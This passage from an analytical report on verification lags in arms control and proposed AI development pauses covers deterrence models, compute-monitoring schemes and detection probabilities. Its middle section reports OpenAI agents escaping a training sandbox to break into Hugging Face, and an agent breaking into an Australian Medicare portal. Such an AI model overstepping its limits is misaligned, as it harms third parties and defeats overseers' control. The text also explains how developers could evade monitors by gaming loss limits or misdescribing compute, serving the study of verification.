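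Boris Yeltsin privately admitted the violation to Bush in February 1992 and confirmed it publicly in May. Meselson's team then visited Sverdlovsk, where autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. Nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Meselson changed his mind and published the findings in 1994.

That did not settle whether the programme had ended. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories but had let the talks fail by 1996, and three of the laboratories had still not been opened in 2014. Russia says it has no illegal biological weapons activity (NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*). In 1998 a senior Russian general was still denying that the Sverdlovsk base had caused the outbreak.

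### Uranium enrichment in North Korea

Inspectors discovered North Korea's first nuclear violation quickly. In May 1992 its government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal and signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, and in return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

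The second violation was harder to detect. North Korea began acquiring equipment to enrich uranium in the late 1990s, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Enrichment needs no reactor and can take place in an ordinary-looking building, so the monitors at the frozen plutonium site could not have noticed it. American officials suspected it by 1999, concluded in mid-2002 that the effort was serious, and confronted North Korea that October. They said North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea replied that it had only asserted a right to nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of hostility and of falling years behind on the reactors.

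The US and its partners stopped the oil shipments from December 2002. Within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium plant, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. American officials acknowledged in 2007 that they were less certain how far the enrichment work had advanced, but in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern enrichment plant.

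### What ended cooperation?

The table compares the four cases. Some dates are approximate, and the missile's starting date depends on when the tests first broke the treaty.

| | 9M729 missile | CFC-11 | Soviet biological weapons | North Korean enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach began | About 2008 | By November 2011 | March 1975 | Late 1990s |
| First signal abroad | 2008 | By 2016 | October 1979 | By 1999 |
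| Attribution | Russia from the start | June 2018 to May 2019, in part | October 1989 | Mid-2002 |
| Public finding | July 2014 | May 2018 | Accusation in 1980, admission in 1992 | October 2002 |
| First penalty or enforcement | December 2017 | July 2018 | None beyond protests and talks | December 2002 |
| Breach to public finding | About 6 years | 6.5 years | 5 years to accusation, 17 to admission | About 4 years |
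| Finding to response | 3.4 years | 2 months | No penalty | 2 months |
| Agreement | Lapsed in 2019 | In force | In force | Collapsed by 2003 |

The observation lag does not explain which agreements collapsed. The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States suspected a violation from about the time of the first tests. Most of the delay came later, while officials interpreted the evidence and decided what to do. Doubts about the evidence helped Russia deny the breach, but the US government had reached a firm conclusion by 2014, so they did not stop it from acting. It hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and keep the treaty. When the United States withdrew, Trump also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles, so even Russian compliance might not have saved the treaty.

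Doubt mattered most in the Soviet case, where it helped protect the programme throughout the 1980s. Better evidence still did not lead to a penalty, because Western governments were also negotiating German reunification and arms reductions with Gorbachev and had reasons not to weaken him. In North Korea, the US responded promptly to a breach that was still years from producing a bomb. That response ended the 1994 agreement, and North Korea resumed the plutonium work that the agreement had stopped.

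### Detection without a response

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?* that negotiators paid too much attention to whether they could detect cheating. A government that considers cheating also asks what will happen if others catch it. If it expects no serious response, better detection will not deter it.

Iklé gave several reasons why a victim might hold back. The evidence may be ambiguous or too secret to publish, and rearming is expensive and may be unpopular. Leaders who negotiated the agreement may not want to admit that it has failed. A violator can take advantage of this reluctance with denials and counter-accusations, as Russia did over the 9M729. *After Deployment*, the title of Wolfsthal's (2017) testimony on how the United States should respond to that missile, echoes Iklé's title.

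The lag threshold for grim trigger assumes that the victim always retaliates once it knows of a breach. Suppose instead that it retaliates for good with probability ρ, and otherwise keeps cooperating and puts up with the cheating for good. The condition for cooperation becomes

**δ^(K+1) ≥ g/[ρ(π + g)].**

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.5/ρ. At δ = 0.9, an 80% chance of retaliation cuts the longest tolerable lag from five periods to three. If a potential violator puts the chance of retaliation at 50% or less, cooperation fails however patient the players are, even if detection is immediate.

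Governments could commit in advance to a particular response, but the North Korean case shows the risk of a response that ends the whole agreement. A smaller penalty might have preserved the plutonium freeze, but it might also have taught North Korea that it could cheat without serious consequences. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

### Why some agreements survive long breaches

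The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention both survived years of hidden violations. One reason is that the violators gained less than they might have. Illegal CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitutes, which was enough to tempt the owners of small factories, but China itself gained very little from it. China's small gain also made the breach easier to stop, because the government could prosecute the factories without admitting that it had broken the treaty itself.

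The Soviet Union took much greater risks for its biological weapons. Yet Leitenberg found that its stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of traditional strains, despite years of work to improve them through genetic engineering. Its delivery systems could have reached Europe and China, but not the continental United States outside Alaska. The breach was therefore dangerous, but 15 years of cheating had not given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over its main rival.

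The United States also had little reason to retaliate in kind. It had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before negotiating the convention, so its restraint had never depended on Soviet restraint. In the running example's terms, its g was probably negative. The convention could survive a Soviet violation because it did not rely on the threat of American rearmament.

The INF Treaty had weaker protection of this kind. Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the 9M729 missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage. That may help explain why the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after finding that Russia had violated it. But the US was giving up missiles it might want against China, and the treaty gave it little in return if Russia did not comply.

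Whether the damage can be undone also matters. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra CFC-11 will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by up to about three years over Antarctica. They expected a much longer delay if the emissions continued. Because the ozone layer recovers over decades, the other parties could discover the breach after five years and still prevent most of the harm. Other parties have no similar remedy once a state has built and tested a nuclear weapon.

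Membership of the Montreal Protocol brings benefits that a violator could lose. Richer members pay into a fund that helps developing countries replace banned chemicals, and the protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members. The other parties can therefore put pressure on a violator without producing CFCs themselves. Neither the US nor Russia had a comparable reason to stay in the INF Treaty.

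Slow technological change also makes late discovery less harmful. A factory that secretly made CFC-11 in 2013 gained no advantage that would last after inspectors closed it. An agreement between AI developers would have less of this protection, because an unauthorised training run could leave a company with a better model and the knowledge of how to build the next one, even if the run stopped.

### The violations that are missing from the record

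These cases cannot show how long violations usually stay hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for a breach that remains secret. Suppose breaches begin at a steady rate over 30 years, and each has a 5% chance per year of being discovered. The true average delay is then about 20 years. But at the end of the 30 years, a historian would know of only about half the breaches, and the average delay among those would be about eight years.

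The choice of cases can also bias the sample in the other direction, making monitoring look less effective than it is. This comparison deliberately uses violations that took years to establish, so it leaves out those that inspectors found within weeks and those that governments resolved in private. It also leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it, which are hard to identify because deterrence leaves few traces when it works.

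Discovery depends partly on where people look and partly on luck. If Pasechnik had not defected in 1989, Western governments might have doubted the scale of the Soviet programme for several more years. An Iranian exile group revealed the secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Measuring stations made it possible to trace some of the increase in CFC-11 to eastern China, but few parts of the world have such stations, and scientists could not determine the source of the rest at the time. Later measurements suggested that western and tropical Asia had contributed, according to UNEP, but no public finding identifies specific producers there.

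Agreements that governments never signed are also missing from the record. Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for inspections makes arms control rare, which implies that negotiators tend to abandon the agreements that would be hardest to monitor. The treaties that do get signed are disproportionately those whose parties thought they could tolerate some delay in verification, or did not depend much on it. For example, the two most powerful members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to it only after removing the inspections. The survival of such treaties is therefore weak evidence that a new agreement could withstand the same delay, especially if each side would gain much more from cheating.

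## How long a hidden breach between AI developers could be tolerated

In a standard repeated game, a violator may profit for years and still lose in the end, because the others can punish it in every later period. That may not hold between AI developers, because a company that secretly trained better models for long enough might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer punish it.

### When a lead becomes permanent

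Suppose two developers agree to pause, and one of them secretly starts to race. The payoffs are those of the running example, now counted per year. Let L be the total delay before the other developer stops the violator's lead from growing. Let C be the time the violator must race alone before its lead becomes decisive, meaning that the other developer can no longer reverse it. The violator then gets W every year from then on, where W is more than the 3 per year that the pause would have brought.

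If L is shorter than C, the violator gets 5 per year until the response and 1 per year afterwards. The earlier condition, r × L ≤ ln 2, then decides whether cheating pays . If L is longer than C, the response comes too late to matter and cheating pays at any interest rate. Restraint is therefore safe only if

**observation lag + reporting interval + response lag < C.**

This condition is the arms-control principle of timely warning, applied to a technological lead and to the longest possible wait for a report. If C is one year, this condition is stricter than the ordinary one at any interest rate below 69%.

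When the response comes too late, a patient developer can gain more from cheating than an impatient one. With W at 10 and C at one year, cheating raises the violator's average payoff by 3.8 per year at a discount rate of 100%, but by 6.5 at a rate of 10%, because a patient developer puts more weight on the permanent prize.

Nobody knows what C is, and a violator would have to guess too. Suppose instead that a developer racing alone has a constant chance of reaching a decisive lead, at a rate of h per year, so that it takes 1/h years on average. If nobody ever responded, the violator would average A = (5r + hW)/(r + h) per year, which lies between 5 and W. Deterrence then requires

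**(r + h) × L ≤ ln[(A − 1)/(A − 3)].**

When h is zero, this reduces to the ordinary condition. The table gives the longest total delay that still deters cheating when r is 10%. When W is 5, a decisive lead simply makes the violator's temporary payoff permanent, and when W is 10, it also doubles that payoff.

| Average time to a decisive lead | W = 5 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 422 days | 171 days |
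| 12 months | 230 days | 88 days |
| 6 months | 120 days | 45 days |
| 3 months | 62 days | 23 days |

Greater patience barely changes these figures. Even if r falls to zero, the tolerable delay is only about a quarter of the average time to a decisive lead when W is 10, and 69% of it when W is 5. In the standard game, by contrast, sufficiently patient players can tolerate any fixed lag when the evidence is exact.

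The model allows too long a delay before detection because it assumes that a violator caught in time keeps no head start. But a developer that expects its own race to end in disaster would put W well below 3 and have much less reason to cheat, which may make a longer delay tolerable.

### How fast could a rival pull ahead?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These gaps are not estimates of C. Trailing companies have kept catching up, so a lead of a few months has not been decisive so far. But a breach that stayed hidden for four months could take an American company from behind its rivals to well ahead of them.

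How long a hidden breach can be tolerated also depends on who starts ahead. Suppose a decisive lead is 18 months of progress at the normal pace, an American developer starts nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and both agree to stop. The American developer would need to cheat for nine months to gain a decisive lead, while the Chinese one would need 27, or somewhat less if copying is easier than leading. China would therefore need much faster warning of an American breach than the United States would need of a Chinese one. If they agreed to continue at half speed instead of stopping, a violator would pull ahead half as fast and both times would double.

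The faster AI progresses, the more progress a given lag in verification can hide. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data on 13 models that OpenAI had trained since 2022 and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. By this measure, a four-month lag now hides as much progress as a 28-month lag did before. The lag would have to shrink to 17 days to hide no more progress than a four-month lag used to.

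OpenAI published these figures in November, about nine months after the loss began to fall faster. Outsiders could test the models it released in the meantime, but they could not see the loss curve.

Loss may exaggerate the change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up all at once, in which case the steep fall in loss need not continue. Measures of what models can do show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that on Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, and at different times. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan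 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

If the true factor is two, four months of undetected work now yields as much progress as eight months used to, and C has halved. The larger uncertainty is whether the acceleration will compound as AI does more of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic's overall progress is already twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gives a sceptical view of such self-improvement. If Cotra is right, C will shrink while an agreement is in force, and a reporting schedule that was fast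 enough when the parties signed could soon be too slow.

### How long recent incidents stayed hidden

No developer has yet broken an agreement to pause, but two incidents at OpenAI show how long it can take to discover what AI systems have done. In the first, agents in a training run escaped their test environment and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 4 July their activity caused an outage inside OpenAI. The company closed the security hole they had used, but they soon found another.

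Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Nolan reports that the company had contained the attack and informed the police on its own. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because of the attack. That was 55 days after the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" weeks earlier (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Much of the delay therefore came from OpenAI's failure to recognise evidence it already had, which more sensors would not have fixed.

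News of the second incident took longer to reach the people affected. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
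|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then waited about a month to tell the agency, and its message went to an inbox for tips from the public. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. The observation lag of up to 54 days was the longest part of the total delay, but 38 days passed after OpenAI had the evidence.

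These figures are an imperfect guide to a deliberate breach. OpenAI had no plan to attack anyone, while a company breaking a pause would try to hide the breach. Hugging Face also had its own systems to watch, whereas a secret training run has no victim to notice it. These differences suggest a hidden run could take longer to discover, unless inspectors were looking for it.

Retaliation also takes time. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs usually last three to four months, so a developer that resumed training on the day it learned of a breach would wait that long for a new model. With the 83 days before OpenAI told the Australian agency, the total delay is about six months, longer than any in the table's column for W = 10. A government with the power to halt the violator's run could respond much faster, since it would not have to wait for rivals to catch up.

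### What the 2026 commitments would reveal

None of the main public commitments gives rivals a date by which they would learn of a breach. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

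- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports

These layers cover safety practices but not the speed of development. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so a rival might not learn what it finds. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

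The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could speed up warnings about accidents that both governments want to contain, but a government racing in secret would have no reason to report itself.

Anthropic committed to delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was using the time for later stages of their training. Others replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay, and that the company would be risking its reputation for little gain.

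Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, could check such a claim, but they might not be able to show rivals the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence, but a rival would have to trust METR on those conclusions.

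Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, presents a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The two views are compatible because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A company delayed by six weeks could lose its place in the race even if dangerous systems arrive at nearly the same time.

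Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates how much each rule would delay two milestones if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
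|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Short waiting periods need fast monitoring. If a company ignored a 14-day wait, a quarterly report might reveal the breach only after the wait would have ended, and the company could ignore the wait again with its next model.

Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A number is easier to check than a general promise of caution, if developers report it honestly. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make large advances while staying within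 the limit.

Developers could also manipulate the loss measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. The three would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a wider set of rules.

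### Would developers race if they could trust each other?

Anthropic delayed its training run without any promise from its rivals. That is hard to reconcile with a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which pausing alone is the worst outcome. But if the delay hurt Anthropic as little as Lifland's model suggests, it is weak evidence of what the company would do when restraint would hurt it a lot.

Amodei argues more generally that responsible behaviour can be in a company's own interest. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In terms of the running example, g is negative for such practices, so companies would adopt them without any threat of punishment.

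Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so induces others to race. Amodei accepts that his approach works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. His argument is convincing for practices a company can adopt while racing, such as better testing, but much weaker for slowing down, because a company that slows down gives up the lead that makes its example influential.

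A company might also race because it thinks it would be safer than its rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would look irresponsible to that developer. If two companies each believed this about themselves, both would race even if neither cared about profit, though both might prefer a pause they could verify.

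In the trust dilemma described earlier, a player needed to be only 50% confident that the other would pause. If pausing while the other races led to a permanent defeat worth −5 instead of 0, the player would need to be 86% confident. Two developers who both wanted to pause could therefore still race if neither could detect a breach in time.

### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Monitoring the slowdown could also look suspicious, since developers might exchange computing figures much as the lysine cartel's members exchanged output figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls some of the most useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

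Companies could reduce the legal risk by making separate commitments. Kaplan says each developer could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. But companies that avoid an agreement give up a shared reporting schedule and a planned response, which leave a company worse off if it commits a breach. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards, but it does not permit them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

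A law could solve both problems by setting the limit itself. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block dangerous training runs inside companies as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing risk is still poor. Such a law would also penalise breaches directly instead of relying on the threat of a renewed race, but it would not bind developers in China.

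### Is domestic pacing enough without China?

Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants American companies to slow down under common rules while the United States keeps its chip export controls and seeks an understanding with China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for staying ahead on the grounds that powerful AI could help the Chinese government repress its citizens and change the balance of power. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that the company treats its beliefs about this competition as beyond question.

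If Chinese developers keep their present speed, a lead of 6 to 12 months lets American developers take at most that much longer to reach a given level of capability before they fall behind. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would use up or exceed the lead, unless export controls also slowed China down. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room to take reasonable precautions.

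Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible lead. He thinks the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

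The disagreement depends mainly on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, which nobody has measured. If a few extra months are enough, domestic rules could provide them without a treaty. If it takes years, the United States would need an agreement with China, and each country would have to detect the other's breaches before the other gained a decisive lead from them.

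## Monitoring the computing power of AI developers

If a secret lead can become permanent within months, rivals need evidence within weeks of a breach. Computing power, or *compute*, is the easiest part of AI development to measure, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips (often graphics processing units, or GPUs), which are harder to hide than ideas or code. But developers also use these chips to serve customers, and many would keep running during a slowdown, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

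Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides compute monitoring into two checks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, even proposals that set no limit on compute. For example, auditors can't confirm that a company is waiting 14 days before it uses a new model internally unless they know what all its internal chips are running.

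Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs would not be enough, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed. A rival might also steal them. To slow this research, auditors have to track the compute used for experiments too.

### From a chip count to a published report

Monitoring starts with an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and a search for one huge building could miss a large project because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap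 and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would add a global registry, a record of who has held each chip, and identity checks on buyers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests comparing chipmakers' sales records with the compute that companies declare, with satellite images and electricity use as further checks.

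*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a detailed procedure in which each company would keep a log of all the work its chips do. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours used, who ran the job, and the model or the code and datasets involved. For research jobs, it would also record which AI agent started the job and which other jobs and agents that job started. These extra records matter more as agents do more of the research, since a human manager may not know about every experiment.

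The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as *capabilities* work if it helps to make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the definition has many edge cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with work that isn't counted as capabilities work.

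Every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its compute. Dean and Larsen give one example with a slowdown and one without.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Adding the customer work that the company later trains on brings the capabilities share to 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to make advanced AI safe, and would use the time to set up a more lasting agreement.

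An outside auditor would check each report. The report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through a channel where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later moving to financial filings. They expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully. That could help with failures like OpenAI's in 2026, when the company overlooked evidence it already had.

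Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown that companies had strong reasons to evade. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. The size of the possible breach depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research, which is 40% more than the agreement allows. That would be a serious breach, but 21% is still only about a third of the 64% in the example without a slowdown.

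### What can 30 projects reveal?

Suppose a company misdescribes 5% of the compute in the category from which the 30 projects are drawn. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the misdescribed compute, so the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws hits it is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

When the draws are weighted by compute, 30 draws have a 79% chance of including some of the false 5%, whether the false work is one project or a hundred. If every project instead had the same chance of selection, and the false work were a single project among 1,000, the chance would be only 3%.

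But a reviewer who reads a false description may not recognise it. If reviewers recognise a fraction s of the false descriptions they see, the chance that one report exposes the breach falls to

**1 − (1 − 0.05s)^30.**

The average number of two-week reports needed to detect a breach is one divided by this chance. The figures in the table are for a breach that starts at the beginning of a reporting period.

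| False descriptions that reviewers recognise | Chance that one report exposes the breach | Average time to detection | Time until detection is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 18 days | 4 weeks |
| Half | 53% | 26 days | 8 weeks |
| One in five | 26% | 54 days | 20 weeks |
| One in ten | 14% | 100 days | 40 weeks |

Reviewers' ability to recognise false descriptions therefore matters at least as much as the frequency of reports. If a decisive lead takes six months on average and is worth 10 a year, the model in the previous section allows a total delay of 45 days. Reviewers who recognise half of the false descriptions would leave an average of 19 days for a response, while those who recognise one in five would usually be too late.

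These times could be too short, because the calculation assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising the false work in each report. If a description is plausible enough to fool every reviewer, drawing the same project again does not help. The calculation also assumes that the company cannot influence the draw, and leaves out the time an auditor needs to check each report.

On the other hand, a 5% breach would gain the company very little. In the slowdown example, the other research takes up 11% of all compute, so the misdescribed part would be about half a percent of all compute and would increase capabilities research by only 3%. To increase it by a quarter, the company would have to misdescribe 43% of the other research. Even reviewers who recognise only one false description in ten would then have a 73% chance of exposing the breach with each report. *There is no need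 for mutually trusted chips* sensibly proposes that such systems should make any evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

Honest companies will sometimes fail the review too, because the line between capabilities research and other research is blurred. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of honest descriptions, 26% of honest reports will contain at least one rejection. If they also recognize every false description, 84% of reports with a 5% breach will contain at least one, which is only about three times the rate for honest reports. A rejected description should therefore lead to a closer look at the company's logs before anyone imposes a penalty.

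The 30 projects also reveal little about the half of the company's compute that serves customers. If the company falsely claimed that a tenth of this half was serving customers, it could use 5% of its total compute for something else, and a sample of research projects would never include that use. Auditors need other ways to check how those chips are used.

### Layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. It considers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and assumes that a government may be trying to hide a breach. The first six rows of the table show these layers, and the last three show other mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart discuss. The entries for speed and intrusiveness are rough judgements based on how each method works.

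| Method | What it observes | Speed | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of each chip's activity | Almost immediate | High without confidential analysis | Some exist, but not secure enough |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips | Live recording, later analysis | High without confidential analysis | In development |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Seconds to hours | Low | Early experiments |
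| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Unpredictable | Moderate | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Whatever staff reveal | At each round | Moderate | Ready |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find | Unpredictable | High, without consent | Ready |
| Physical inspections | Number and location of chips | At each visit, or live with cameras | Moderate | Ready |
| Limits on data flow | Whether the limit is in place | Immediate | Low | Needs small changes to existing technology |
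| Re-running declared work | Whether the work was genuine | After the event | High without a trusted site | In development |

The methods that reveal most about what a chip is doing are generally the least ready. Security features in chips can provide attestation, a signed statement about what program is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026 (2026)*, a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, attestation requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It is also typically unsuitable for running the largest models at scale.

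Limits on data flow prevent a breach instead of detecting one. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group can serve customers but can't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the company's code.

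Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew about a secret training run and each independently had a 2% chance per month of reporting it, the probability of at least one report in a given month would be 64%. With five people, it would be 10%. Automating AI research could make both methods less effective by reducing the number of people a secret project needs.

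Several layers are harder to evade than one, but they can also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the six layers independently has a 50% chance of detecting a breach in a given period and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, the inspectorate catches 98% of breaches but accuses an honest company 26% of the time. If it requires alarms from at least two layers, it catches 89% of breaches and accuses an honest company 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises from under 4 to about 27.

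*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used analogue sensors to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into GPUs. A program learned to recognise the current of a chip that is idle or serving customers, and raised an alarm at any other pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate, but at that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that persist or appear on many chips at once, because a large training run should cause such alarms. The method also relies on the permitted work being recorded honestly. Kimpson found that the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem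 if the recording is corrupt, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

With a sensor delay of three seconds, an inspector could act on an alarm before the next report, for example by checking the chip's log the same day. If the readings only go into a fortnightly report, rivals may still wait two weeks for them.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

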